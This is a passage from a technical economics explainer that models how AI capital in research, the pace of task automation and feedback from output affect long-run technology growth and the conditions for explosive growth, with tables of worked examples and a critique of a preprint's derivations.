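| 0.3 | −44% | 50% to 1% | 10 |

When σ is close to 1, the long-run rule is correct but of little use for forecasting the next few decades. With σ = 1.1, an initial share of 10% rises to only about 14% in 20 years. A forecaster could treat such an economy as Cobb-Douglas for a decade or two with little error, but the resulting growth rate would not be the long-run rate.

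Errors in AI's initial share matter relatively little because the formula contains the share's logarithm. With perfect substitutes, the crossover comes 12 years later if AI's share today is 0.1% instead of 1%.

The growth rate of AI capital matters more. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the cognitive labour of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year, a continuous rate of about 300%. At that rate, a perfect substitute would go from 1% to 50% of research input in about 18 months, so growth this fast need not last for decades to matter. The growth rate of M does not determine whether AI labour is a close enough substitute for human researchers.

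### How technology growth follows research input

Once research input grows at a constant rate, technology growth still needs time to reach its resting point. Replacing n with g_E in the equation for the growth rate of g, and multiplying by g, gives

dg/dt = λ × g_E × g − (1 − φ) × g².

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that approaches a ceiling. To solve it, work with u = 1/g. Because du/dt = −(dg/dt)/g², the equation becomes

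du/dt = (1 − φ) − λ × g_E × u.

The right-hand side is zero at u = (1 − φ)/(λ × g_E), and any gap between u and this value shrinks at the constant rate λ × g_E. Turning u back into g gives the whole path:

g(t) = g* / [1 + (g*/g(0) − 1) × e^(−λ × g_E × t)], with g* = λ × g_E/(1 − φ).

If technology growth begins far below g*, it follows an S-shaped curve. It first rises almost exponentially, at a rate close to λ × g_E, and then levels off as ideas become harder to find. As it approaches g*, the remaining gap shrinks at the rate λ × g_E.

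The speed of the final approach to long-run growth does not depend on φ, which affects only the long-run rate itself. In the example, half of the remaining gap closes every 3.5 years if research input grows 20% a year, every 24 years if it grows 2.9%, and every 69 years if it grows 1%. An economy in which AI capital dominates research therefore grows faster and approaches its long-run rate sooner. A lower λ slows the approach even when the returns to research stay the same. With λ = 0.5 and 1 − φ = 1.55, long-run growth is still 6.5%, but each halving of the gap takes 6.9 years.

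The adjustment takes longer than these half-lives imply when technology growth starts far from its resting point. Suppose technology is growing 1% a year when research input suddenly starts to grow at 20%. Technology growth gets halfway to 6.5% in 10 years and nine-tenths of the way in 20.

In practice, the growth rate of research input would rise gradually, because AI's share has to rise first. The next table combines the two delays for perfect substitutes, starting from an AI share of 1% and technology growth of 0.32%.

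| Year | AI's input share | Growth of research input | Long-run formula applied to that growth | Actual technology growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 6% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 31% | 6.9% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 75% | 15.3% | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 95% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 | 99% | 19.9% | 6.4% | 5.7% |

Machines supply half of research input in year 24, when technology is still growing only 0.6% a year. Growth takes another 15 years to reach half of its final rate. Research input has to grow quickly for some time before its level is high enough to produce ideas much faster. In year 20, AI does almost a third of the research but has little effect on growth, so an observer could wrongly conclude that the effect will stay small.

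### When the economy does not settle

Le Van and colleagues showed in October 2026 that a balanced path can be unstable and give way to cycles of high and low innovation, which continue without any outside shock. In their Solow-type model, people save a fixed fraction of output, and fixed fractions of savings and workers go to research.

They depend on the combination of discrete periods, obsolescence and a strongly negative φ. The difficulty of research in each period depends on the previous period's stock of knowledge, and this delay lets the economy overshoot.

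Suppose that knowledge is 1% above its trend, half of it becomes obsolete each period, the population grows 10% per period, and research labour has an exponent of 0.4. About half of next period's knowledge is carried over from this period, which by itself would leave knowledge about 0.5% above trend. New ideas make up the other half. If φ = −2.1, they are 2.1% below their trend, which lowers the total by about 1.1%. Knowledge ends up roughly 0.6% below trend. Each later swing is smaller, so the economy converges to its trend.

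If φ = −3.5, new ideas fall enough to put knowledge 1.3% below trend. Small deviations then grow until the economy settles into a two-period cycle. With these values, the balanced path is unstable when φ is below −2.96. Cycles of any length exist when φ is below about −6.6, though the economy need not converge to all of them. Cycles can also arise when research spending affects innovation. In one such example, knowledge alternates between 19% above trend and 12% below.

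Most of this depends on fast obsolescence. If 2% of knowledge becomes obsolete each period instead of 50%, φ must be below roughly −97 to meet the same condition. With no obsolescence, no value of φ meets it at ordinary growth rates. Le Van and colleagues note that the estimate of φ for the American economy, about −2, lies in the stable region.

They have not examined CES research functions, and leave open whether substitution between AI and human researchers would dampen the cycles or complementarity would amplify them. In the running example, there is no cycle in the limiting case where AI capital does all the research. With research input growing 20% a year, 2% annual obsolescence and φ = −2.1, knowledge that is 1% above trend is still 0.75% above it a year later, and the deviation keeps shrinking without changing sign.

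## Adding continuing automation when researchers are the bottleneck

When human researchers and AI capital are complements (σ below 1) and each does a fixed set of tasks, long-run growth depends only on the number of people. In the running example, technology growth ends up at 0.32% a year even though AI capital grows 20% a year. But machines keep taking over new tasks. If they do so steadily, people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and long-run growth can stay above 0.32%.

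### Baumol's cost disease in research

The economist William Baumol and his co-authors studied economies in which productivity rises quickly in some industries and hardly at all in others. Their best-known example, retold in Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol’s Cost Disease*, is the string quartet. Playing a Beethoven quartet takes four musicians the same number of minutes as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' wages have risen anyway, because musicians would otherwise leave for better-paid jobs, so live music has become more expensive relative to factory goods. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus found the same pattern in American industry data for 1948–2001. Industries with little technical progress had rising relative prices and falling relative output.

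Some steps of a research project improve quickly and others slowly. Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Suppose a project takes a researcher 50 hours of calculation and 50 hours of deciding what to calculate. A computer that calculates instantly doubles the number of projects the researcher can finish in a year, which is the most that faster calculation can achieve. Almost the whole cost of a project is then the researcher's wages. To double output again, machines would have to take over 25 of the remaining 50 hours.

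### What continuing automation adds

In the task model of Aghion and colleagues, machines do a share b of research tasks and people do the remaining 1 − b. Collecting the terms for each input gives

E = [(M/b^(1/(1 − σ)))^ρ + (L/(1 − b)^(1/(1 − σ)))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The expression with M is the effective amount of AI capital, and the expression with L is the effective number of researchers. When b rises, the effective number of researchers rises because the same people have fewer tasks to cover, while the effective amount of AI capital falls because the same machines have more tasks to cover. Aghion and colleagues found it surprising that, when tasks are complements, automation acts like an improvement in people rather than in machines.

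If AI capital is very plentiful, its term shrinks to nothing, since ρ is negative. Research input then approaches

L/(1 − b)^(1/(1 − σ)).

Tadepalli proves that research input can never exceed this amount, however much AI capital there is. Now let the human share of tasks, 1 − b, shrink at a constant rate x. The ceiling then grows at

n + x/(1 − σ).

The ceiling's growth rate has three parts. The first is n, the growth rate of the number of researchers. The second is x, because automation leaves fewer tasks to divide among them, so the number of researchers per remaining task grows at n + x. The third is σx/(1 − σ), because work is scarce on fewer tasks and plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for that scarcity. If σ is zero, nothing can make up for it, and the ceiling grows only at n + x, as in the example of the 100-hour project.

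With x = 2% and σ = 0.5, research input grows at 1% + 2% + 2% = 5% a year. Technology grows at r times that rate:

g = λ/(1 − φ) × [n + x/(1 − σ)] = 5%/3.1 = 1.6% a year.

This growth rate is five times the 0.32% that population growth alone would sustain. Automating 2% of the remaining human tasks each year is not especially fast, since halving the list takes 35 years. Aghion and colleagues call the extra term a "boost" from continued automation. In this example, it would keep technology growing at 1.3% a year even if the number of researchers stayed constant.

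### Why AI capital sets a second limit

The formula cannot hold for every x. With x = 15% and σ = 0.5, it implies that research input grows 31% a year, while AI capital grows only 20%. Machines would eventually be doing nearly every task, and there would be too few of them to sustain that growth. Aghion and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that AI capital grows faster than the effective number of researchers.

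Without that assumption, research input is subject to both limits, and in the long run it grows at the smaller of

m and n + x/(1 − σ).

Tadepalli proves a version of this minimum rule for AI research, in a model where better AI technology both widens the range of tasks AI can do and makes each chip more productive. If chips only become more productive, people remain the bottleneck, while widening the range of tasks without more productive chips spreads the same machine labour more thinly. Neither kind of progress can therefore replace the other indefinitely.

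| Automation speed, x | Years to halve the human share of tasks | Long-run technology growth, σ = 0.5 | Long-run technology growth, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| 2% | 35 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 14 | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| 9.5% | 7.3 | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| 13.3% | 5.2 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 6.5% | 6.5% |

Once automation is fast enough for AI capital to become the bottleneck, automating even faster does not raise long-run growth, but only brings the economy to 6.5% growth sooner. If x exceeds m − n (19% here), some researchers eventually return to tasks that machines can also do. Research input then becomes L + M, which still grows at m in the long run.

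### How fast automation has to be

The two limits grow at the same rate when m = n + x/(1 − σ), or

x = (1 − σ)(m − n).

If automation is slower than this, AI's input share eventually falls toward zero. In the running example, machines would have to take over 9.5% of the remaining tasks each year if σ = 0.5, and 13.3% if σ = 0.3. In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth can still be explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

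AI's input share, s, shows where the condition comes from. More machines per person lower the share when tasks are complements, while automation raises it. The odds, s/(1 − s), grow at

[x/b − (1 − σ)(m − n)]/σ.

As b approaches 1, whether AI's input share rises or falls depends on whether x exceeds the threshold. When b is small, x/b is much larger than x, so the share can rise at first even if x is below the threshold. With x = 2% and σ = 0.5, the share rises until machines do about 21% of tasks, then falls toward zero. A laboratory that spends a growing share of its budget on AI may therefore be automating far too slowly for that share to keep growing.

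Tadepalli estimates x for AI research from data by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had skilled professionals complete 96 software and research tasks and timed them. It then measured the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023, this length has doubled every 131 days. Based on how human working time divides between short and long tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. These figures imply that x is about 250% a year. Slightly under half of this comes from better software and the rest from more computing power.

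This is far above 9.5%, but AI capital in AI research is also growing much faster than 20% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the cognitive labour of AI models was growing by about 300% a year, which would raise the threshold to 150% at σ = 0.5. Tadepalli's central estimate is above that threshold, but the lowest value he considers for the distribution of task lengths would put x at about 100%, which is below it.

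The estimate also assumes that a task's length alone determines whether AI can do it, and that the pattern among METR's 96 tasks holds for much longer ones. Most laboratories would also require AI to succeed at a task more than half the time before removing a person, although Tadepalli notes that the doubling time is the same at an 80% success rate. A direct measure should be possible, because Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories of task and rated how far each is automated, but it has published only the totals.

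For AI research, at least, people may not be the tighter limit. When Tadepalli varies his inputs across their plausible ranges, the efficiency of AI software is the tighter limit in 80% of cases. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise concludes that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an acceleration if automation is fast enough, though it calls the evidence indirect. Both results are weak evidence about fields such as medicine or materials science, where machines also have to take over physical work.

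### Three ways automation can end

A constant x means that the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Automation could also stop short, or finish.

If machines never take over some fraction of research tasks, then once b stops rising, the ceiling on research input is a fixed multiple of the number of researchers. The ceiling therefore grows at n, and technology growth returns to 0.32% a year. A smaller fraction raises the multiple, which raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. With σ = 0.5, research input can reach 100 times the number of researchers if people keep 10% of tasks, and 10,000 times if they keep 1%. The level of technology is eventually 4.4 times what it would have been if people had done every task in the first case, and 20 times in the second.

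Some tasks may remain with people even though machines could do them. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* gives examples from the wider economy, such as judges, politicians and doormen at expensive buildings. Law or custom may keep people in these jobs, and growth depends on which tasks firms and governments actually automate. In research, a rule that a person must approve each clinical trial would have the same effect as a technical barrier, unless the number of trials per approver could keep rising.

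If machines instead take over every task by some date, people stop being a bottleneck. Research input becomes L + M, and technology growth rises toward 6.5% a year. Aghion and colleagues warn that full automation may still leave bottlenecks other than people. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits their further gains. If research depends on a physical process that machines can run but not speed up, that process limits growth instead.

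In the remaining case, the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. Long-run technology growth can then lie anywhere between 0.32% and 6.5%, depending on x. If x stays above the threshold, the economy reaches the same long-run growth rate as under full automation, even though people always do some of the tasks. If x stays below it, people still limit research, even as their share of the tasks approaches zero.

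The human share can also shrink toward zero while automation slows. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI needs data about each task, and production generates that data. When tasks are complements, machines eventually do almost everything, but if capital is fixed, the human share falls only as a power of time. People keep some tasks that machines could do because the available computing power is worth more on other tasks.

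If research followed the same pattern, x would fade to zero and technology growth would return to the human rate. Suppose the human share is inversely proportional to time. It halves between years 20 and 40, then takes 40 years to halve again and another 80 to halve once more. The automation rate falls from 2% in year 50 to 0.5% in year 200. At σ = 0.5, this lowers the growth of the research ceiling from 5% to 2%, and it continues to fall toward 1%. The model describes the production of goods, so it is uncertain how well this carries over to research. In a version where output is invested in more capital, Farboodi and colleagues find explosive growth instead.

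### How large a temporary boom can be

An economy whose growth eventually returns to 0.32% may grow much faster for decades first. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) list brief, rapid automation as a cause of very fast growth, separate from the growth of the AI workforce. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* tests this idea with Tom Davidson's 2023 model of the world economy, in which larger training runs let AI do more tasks. The test adds a limit on the share of tasks that AI can ever do.

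| Largest share of tasks AI can do | Peak growth of world output per year | Period of double-digit growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | from 2037 onward |
| 99% | 81% | 2037–2100 |
| 90% | 60% | 2038–2072 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 |
| 20% | 6% | none |

Tasks that are very hard to automate limit growth less than tasks that can never be automated. In one variant, a tenth of tasks need a billion times more training computation than the rest. Growth still peaks at 60% a year, and full automation comes 15 years after growth first reaches double digits. If half of all tasks are that hard, growth peaks at 37% a year and the gap is 41 years.

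The boom is smaller in the running example because AI capital grows at a fixed 20%. Suppose machines start out doing half of research tasks, there is one unit of AI capital per researcher, σ is 0.5, and technology is growing 0.32% a year. The human share of tasks then shrinks 10% a year until automation stops.

| Machines' final share of research tasks | Peak technology growth | Year of peak | Growth in year 50 | Growth in year 100 |
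|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no further automation) | 0.57% | 17 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 3.2% | 24 | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 6.3% | 39 | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| No limit | approaches 6.5% | none | 6.4% | 6.5% |

With a limit of 90%, automation ends in year 16, but growth keeps rising for another eight years because AI capital is still too scarce for growth to reach its ceiling. With a limit of 99%, growth comes within a fraction of a percentage point of the rate under full automation. From about year 13 to year 70, it stays above 1.6%, the rate that automation at 2% a year would sustain forever. The difference between 99% and 100% would hardly matter to most people alive at the start. The much larger booms in Davidson's model require AI capital to grow faster as the economy grows faster.

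## Letting output pay for AI capital

So far, we have assumed that AI capital grows 20% a year. But over long periods, the money to buy it has to come from economic output. Technology growth then both depends on m and affects it, because better technology raises output and higher output pays for more AI capital. Davidson and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop.

### Where growth in AI capital comes from

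Spending on AI capital is total output times the share of output that goes to AI. Dividing this by the price of one unit of AI capital gives the number of units that firms buy. Once the stock grows in step with purchases,

m = growth of output + growth of the share of output spent on AI + rate at which the price of AI capital falls.

The relevant price is the cost of a given amount of research capacity, relative to other goods. It falls when chips get cheaper or when new software gets more research out of each chip.

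The share of output spent on AI cannot rise forever. Trammell and Korinek put American spending on all information processing equipment at $0.5 trillion in 2024, under 2% of GDP. Suppose output grows 3% a year, the price of AI capital falls 7%, and the share rises 10%, which together give the running example's 20%. From 2%, the share would reach a fifth of GDP after about 25 years and all of it after about 41. After that, m could be at most 10%.

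The price of AI capital could keep falling for much longer, but research causes that decline, so a model in which research improves AI capital has to account for it. If the price and the share of output spent on AI capital are constant, AI capital grows at the same rate as output.

### The feedback multiplier

To find that rate, write output as

Y = A × K^α × N^(1 − α),

where K is ordinary capital, N is the number of workers, and 1 − α is labour's share in production (0.6 in the example). Here A is total factor productivity, which raises the output of capital and labour alike. On a balanced growth path, K grows as fast as output, and solving for output growth gives n + g/(1 − α). A 1% rise in A raises output by 1% at first, but by 1.67% once the extra income has paid for more buildings and machines.

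AI capital grows at this rate too, so m = n + g/(1 − α). In the Cobb-Douglas case, with a constant input share s, research input then grows at n + s × g/(1 − α). Multiplying by the returns to research, r, and solving for g gives

g = r × n / (1 − r × s/(1 − α)).

The fraction r × s/(1 − α) measures how much of a technological gain returns as further technological improvement after one round of feedback. Suppose machines do all the research, so s = 1, and technology improves by 1%. Output and AI capital eventually rise by 1.67%, and the extra research improves technology by another 0.54%. The next rounds add 0.29%, then 0.16%, and so on. Including the initial 1%, the gains add up to 2.16%, so the feedback multiplier is 2.16.

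Full automation of research therefore raises long-run technology growth in the running example from 0.32% to only 0.70% a year. AI capital then grows 2.2% a year, so investment alone cannot sustain 20% growth. If AI capital did keep growing 20% a year, technology would grow 6.5% and output 11.8%. The other 8.2 percentage points of growth in AI capital would have to come from a fall in its price every year.

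Published results also depend on what A measures. In many models, technology multiplies only labour, so 1 − α drops out of the formula. Trammell and Korinek use this version with r = 1/3 and find that automating research raises growth from n/3 to n/2. In this version, the running example would give 0.48% instead of 0.70%. The two versions describe the same economy if r changes along with A, from 0.32 to 0.32/0.6 = 0.54. Which result is right therefore depends on which kind of technology the estimate of 0.32 refers to. Erdil and Besiroglu apply it to total factor productivity.

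#### A small effect on growth, a large one on the level

Growth can be much faster while the share of output spent on AI rises. Trammell and Korinek expect a lot of capital to go into research once machines can do it, and they note that spending is low today and so has plenty of room to rise. If machines do all the research and the share of output spent on them rises tenfold, technology ends up 5 times as high as it would have been otherwise. Without the feedback from output, the same increase would raise it only 2.1-fold. In both cases, the level of technology rises but its long-run growth rate does not change.

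The economy also takes a long time to reach its long-run growth rate. If capital keeps pace with output, the gap between current growth and 0.70% halves every 69 years once growth is close to that rate, as it did with human researchers alone.

#### How other elasticities change the result

AI capital still outgrows the number of researchers, though by much less than before, so AI's input share keeps changing unless σ is exactly 1. If σ is above 1, the share approaches 1 and technology growth approaches 0.70%. If σ is below 1 and machines never take over new tasks, growth returns to 0.32%. With m fixed at 20%, the growth rates in these two cases were 6.5% and 0.32%.

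The drift is also extremely slow. With perfect substitutes, AI capital outgrows human researchers by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points a year, so AI's share takes 400 to 850 years to rise from 1% to 50%. In practice, falling prices and a rising share of spending would cause most of the increase.

Continuing automation is limited by the same shortage of machines. At σ = 0.5, automating 2% of the remaining human tasks each year made technology grow 1.6% a year when AI capital was plentiful. That requires research input to grow 5% a year, but technology growth of 1.6% would raise output, and hence AI capital, by only 3.7% a year. Technology growth therefore settles at 0.70%. Raising the automation rate above about 0.6% of the remaining tasks per year adds nothing to long-run growth. Aghion and colleagues assume that capital grows fast enough to avoid this, and point out that it does if, for example,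 φ is above zero, but in the running example φ is −2.1.

### An estimate from computer vision

The size of the multiplier depends on s. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated it for one field of AI research and worked out what would happen if all research came to resemble that field. In their model, people save a constant fraction of output, constant fractions of capital and labour go to research, and the population grows at n. In the notation used here, their balanced growth path is

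g = λ × n / (1 − φ − λ × s).

This is the formula above for technology that multiplies only labour. If research comes to depend more on capital, and its dependence on people falls by no more than the same amount, the long-run growth rate rises.

Besiroglu and colleagues studied 151 deep-learning models published between 2012 and 2021. The models were evaluated on two standard tests, ImageNet (recognising what is in a photograph) and MS COCO (finding objects within one). The researchers measured how much each model improved on the baseline models used at the time. They then compared models from the same period, which had the same stock of ideas to build on, and estimated how the improvement depended on computing and on the skill of the research team.

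Skill was hard to measure, since a headcount would treat a first-year student like a leading scientist. The researchers trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the standing of its journal from its authors' records. The network compressed those records into a single number, which served as the measure of the team's human capital. This measure predicted later citations four to five times as well as common measures such as the h-index.

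| Data | Exponent on computing | Exponent on human capital | Implied s | Predicted productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.11–0.14 | 0.25–0.35 | 0.29–0.31 | 1.6–1.8% |
| Object detection | 0.25 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.41–0.44 | 3.1–3.9% |
| Both combined | 0.15–0.18 | 0.28–0.30 | 0.34–0.37 | 2.1–2.4% |

American science and engineering fields spend 3% to 20% of their research budgets on capital, well below these values of s. Besiroglu and colleagues prefer the combined estimate, which implies that productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as the American average of 1.2% a year between 1948 and 2021. That is 2.6 to 3 times the average of 0.8% since 2000.

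The estimate of s was robust to dropping random parts of the data and to changing the length of the periods. The estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1, which supports the Cobb-Douglas form.

The growth forecast is much less secure than the estimate of s. It uses φ = 0.5 and an exponent of 0.4 on researchers, both from earlier literature, and adds enough capital to reach the estimated share. With n = 1%, this reproduces the forecast of 2.1–2.4%. But the exponent on human capital in the vision data was only about 0.3. Using both estimated exponents in the formula gives growth of 1.2–1.5%, so most of the acceleration disappears. In the running example, where ideas get harder to find much faster, the same values of s raise technology growth from 0.32% to only 0.40%.

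One reason to trust the ratio of the exponents more than their size is that Besiroglu and colleagues had to convert test scores into a measure of technology, and a different conversion could scale both exponents up or down together. But the ratio depends on how human capital is measured, and they acknowledge that human capital has no natural unit. Replacing the network's number for human capital with its square would halve the exponent on human capital and raise s from 0.34 to 0.51.

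Computer vision may also be unusual because it had plenty of labelled images. Extra computing may help less where data are expensive, as in the study of protein structures. Besiroglu and colleagues answer that firms would pay for better data if the research were valuable enough.

These figures date from before large language models took over the field. Later studies have measured related quantities. Whitfill and Wu found a falling wage share and conflicting estimates of σ in data up to 2024. *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* relates the benchmark scores of 131 models from 2020–2025 to their training computation. Doubling the computation was associated with scores 4.5% higher in the full sample and 11.7% higher among 56 leading models from 2024 and 2025. The calculation leaves out research staff, so it cannot give a value for s.

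### When feedback becomes explosive

The growth formula breaks down when r × s = 1 − α, because each trip around the loop then produces as much technology as went in, and the gains add up to infinity. In the running example, this would require s to be 1.86, but s cannot exceed 1. So output can fund any amount of AI research without causing an explosion, as long as labour keeps its share in production.

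A different estimate of r would change this. Ekerdt and Wu estimate r at about 0.6 after correcting for the falling average ability of researchers. If that figure refers to total factor productivity, a fully automated research sector would be exactly at the threshold. If it refers to technology that multiplies only labour, growth would be 1.5% a year.

What happens at the threshold differs from what happens beyond it. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at some finite date, which is the usual meaning of explosive growth. If all capital keeps pace with output, technology growth follows

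dg/dt = λ × n × g + [λ × s/(1 − α) − (1 − φ)] × g².

When the bracket is negative, growth settles at a constant rate. When it is zero, the growth rate grows exponentially at rate λn, which is a Type I explosion. With λ = 1 and n = 1%, the growth rate doubles every 70 years. When the bracket is positive, the g² term dominates and produces a Type II explosion.

Aghion and colleagues describe several routes to explosive growth. If machines do all the work of producing goods and technology improves at a steady rate, each machine builds more machines per year than the last, which leads to a Type I explosion. If machines do all the research while people produce the goods, output becomes infinite in finite time. The second result requires φ to be above zero, because their version assumes that λ = 1 and that technology multiplies only labour. They point out that this may not be possible, since AI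 can make researchers better at finding ideas without increasing the number of ideas to be found.

A Type II explosion does not require full automation of either production or research. Suppose machines do half the tasks in each, λ = 1, and φ = 0.5. One trip around the loop then produces a gain twice as large as the original. If population and technology both grow 1% a year at the start, the equation above gives 110 years until the explosion. In practice it would come somewhat later, because capital falls behind output when growth accelerates. If φ is −2.1 instead, one trip produces a gain only 0.32 times the original, and there is no explosion.

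The result that σ above 1 leads to explosive growth "under fairly general conditions" needs the same qualification. Having σ above 1 only brings s to 1, and with the running example's parameters, even s = 1 gives steady growth of 0.70%.

#### Why depreciation does not change the condition

Machines wear out and AI chips become obsolete quickly, but no rate of depreciation can stop an explosion. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) presents a short proof. The original proof contained an error, which Philip Trammell found and corrected. Jones later gave the problem to the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which produced a simpler argument.

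The argument holds the population constant and replaces capital and technology with k = K^(1 − α) and a = A^(1 − φ). This removes the diminishing returns that each variable has in its own equation. If AI capital is a fixed fraction of all capital and d is the depreciation rate, what remains is

dk/dt = c₁ × a^(1/(1 − φ)) − (1 − α) × d × k

da/dt = c₂ × k^(λs/(1 − α)),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Technology drives capital in the upper equation, and capital drives technology in the lower one. Multiplying the two exponents gives r × s/(1 − α), the gain from one trip around the loop. Leaving out depreciation for the moment and dividing one equation by the other shows that k eventually rises as a power of a. The lower equation then becomes da/dt = c × a^η, and η is above 1 exactly when the loop's gain is above 1. A variable that follows this equation with η above 1 reaches infinity in finite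 time.

Depreciation removes a fixed fraction of k each year. In an explosion, additions to k grow faster than k, so the losses eventually become negligible by comparison. Depreciation can delay an explosion, but a loop with a gain above 1 still explodes however fast machines wear out.

A fixed delay has a larger effect than depreciation. Suppose new AI capital takes a year to build and install. This year's AI capital then depends on last year's output, which was finite, so this year's technology and output are also finite. The same reasoning applies to every later year. The delay therefore turns a Type II explosion into a Type I explosion, in which growth can still accelerate without limit. Ord makes the general point that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the time for one trip around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly toward zero.

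### Automating production as well

The threshold r × s = 1 − α can also come within reach from the other side, if machines take over the production of goods and labour's share falls. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider an economy in which investment supplies every input. Output is A × K^α, where K now includes machines that replace workers. They find that growth explodes if

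r + α > 1.

With s = 1, this is the same condition as before. At r = 0.32, the exponent on capital, α, has to exceed 0.68, so labour's share has to fall from 0.6 to below 0.32. The copying argument for returns to scale suggests that α equals 1 once machines can do everything, because a second identical set of machines would double output. In that case any positive r satisfies the condition, however quickly ideas get harder to find.

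The table shows long-run technology growth in the running example when machines take over part of both activities.

| Labour's share in production | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36% | 0.44% | 0.70% |
| 0.4 | 0.38% | 0.54% | 1.7% |
| 0.35 | 0.40% | 0.60% | 4.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.41% | 0.70% | explosive |
| 0.2 | 0.48% | 1.7% | explosive |
| 0.1 | 0.91% | explosive | explosive |
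| 0.05 | explosive | explosive | explosive |

Growth rises slowly at first and then very steeply near the threshold. With fully automated research, reducing labour's share in production from 0.6 to 0.4 adds one percentage point to technology growth. Reducing it further to 0.35 adds another 2.5 points. A forecast for an economy near the threshold therefore depends on small differences in parameters that nobody can measure precisely.

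This supports Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automating research alone may not transform growth, whereas automating production very probably would. If only research is automated, growth still depends on the population, and any acceleration is temporary. But they doubt that research would remain the only automated activity for long. Faster research would lead sooner to machines that can do everything else, which could make the acceleration permanent.

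Once machines can replace production workers, an economy can grow fast without better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology (A) constant and let investment buy both ordinary capital and AI workers. They estimate that hardware able to match a human brain cost about $15,000 in 2023, if the software were as efficient as the brain. At that price, an economy that saved at least 20% of its output would grow more than 30% a year. The growth rate would be constant, and they show that delays of a few years between investment and new AI workers would lower it only slightly. They call any growth above 30% a year "explosive", so their estimate of about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 covers both this case and growth that reaches infinity.

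Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough as people grow richer to prevent the acceleration. Natural resources are a more serious limit, since nobody can manufacture more land. But owners of land and other resources receive less than 5% of income. If their share stayed at 5% after machines replaced all production workers, it would take the place of 1 − α in the condition, and growth would explode once s exceeded 0.16. If resources proved hard to substitute for, their share would rise as machines became abundant, and growth would eventually slow.

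All these thresholds assume that tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form. Jones and Tonetti put the elasticity of substitution between tasks well below 1, which would make growth less explosive. If tasks are complements, half-automated production has less than half the feedback of full automation, people's share of income stays high until machines do nearly all tasks, and the lower rows of the table become attainable only very late. Economic data do not yet show a threshold approaching. Trammell reports that, up to 2025, American growth was not accelerating and information technology's share of capital was not rising sharply.

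### Does explosive growth begin at a critical AI share?

*Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* expresses the condition for an explosion as a critical share of research. People and AI capital are perfect substitutes in its model, output pays for the AI capital, and accumulated computing makes each unit more productive with an elasticity b. Growth is then supposed to be semi-endogenous as long as AI's input share is below

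s* = 1/(r × (1 + b)),

and explosive above it. With the preprint's estimate of b = 0.064, and λ = φ = 0.5, the critical share is 94%.

At any one moment, the formula correctly separates an economy whose feedback is strong enough from one whose feedback is too weak, but AI's share changes over time. The preprint proves that, with fixed growth rates, the share approaches 1 whenever AI capital outgrows the number of researchers. When output pays for AI capital, AI capital does outgrow researchers as long as technology improves, because output then grows faster than the population. So if s* is below 1, the share will eventually cross it from any starting value, even 0.1%, and the current share affects only when that happens. If s* is above 1, the share will never cross it.

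The long-run condition for an explosion is therefore r × (1 + b) > 1, which does not include AI's share. In the running example s* is 2.9, so no amount of AI in research leads to an explosion. With λ = φ = 0.5, r equals 1 and the left-hand side is 1.064, so the predicted explosion depends entirely on b and would disappear if φ were 0.45. Even with λ = φ = 0.5, AI's share would take roughly two centuries to rise from 1% to 10%, starting from technology growth of 1% a year and population growth of 1%.

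The mathematics needs two corrections. The equation for the growth rate wrongly divides everything by 1 − φ, although the preprint derives it correctly for fixed growth rates a page earlier. This error doesn't affect the critical share, but with φ = 0.5 it makes growth accelerate twice as fast as it should.

The preprint makes a more serious error when people and machines are imperfect substitutes. It states that the critical share is higher in this case, but derives it as (s*)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. For σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, so the formula squares s* and lowers the critical share from 0.94 to 0.88, which contradicts the statement. For σ below 1, ρ is negative and the formula gives a critical share above 100%.

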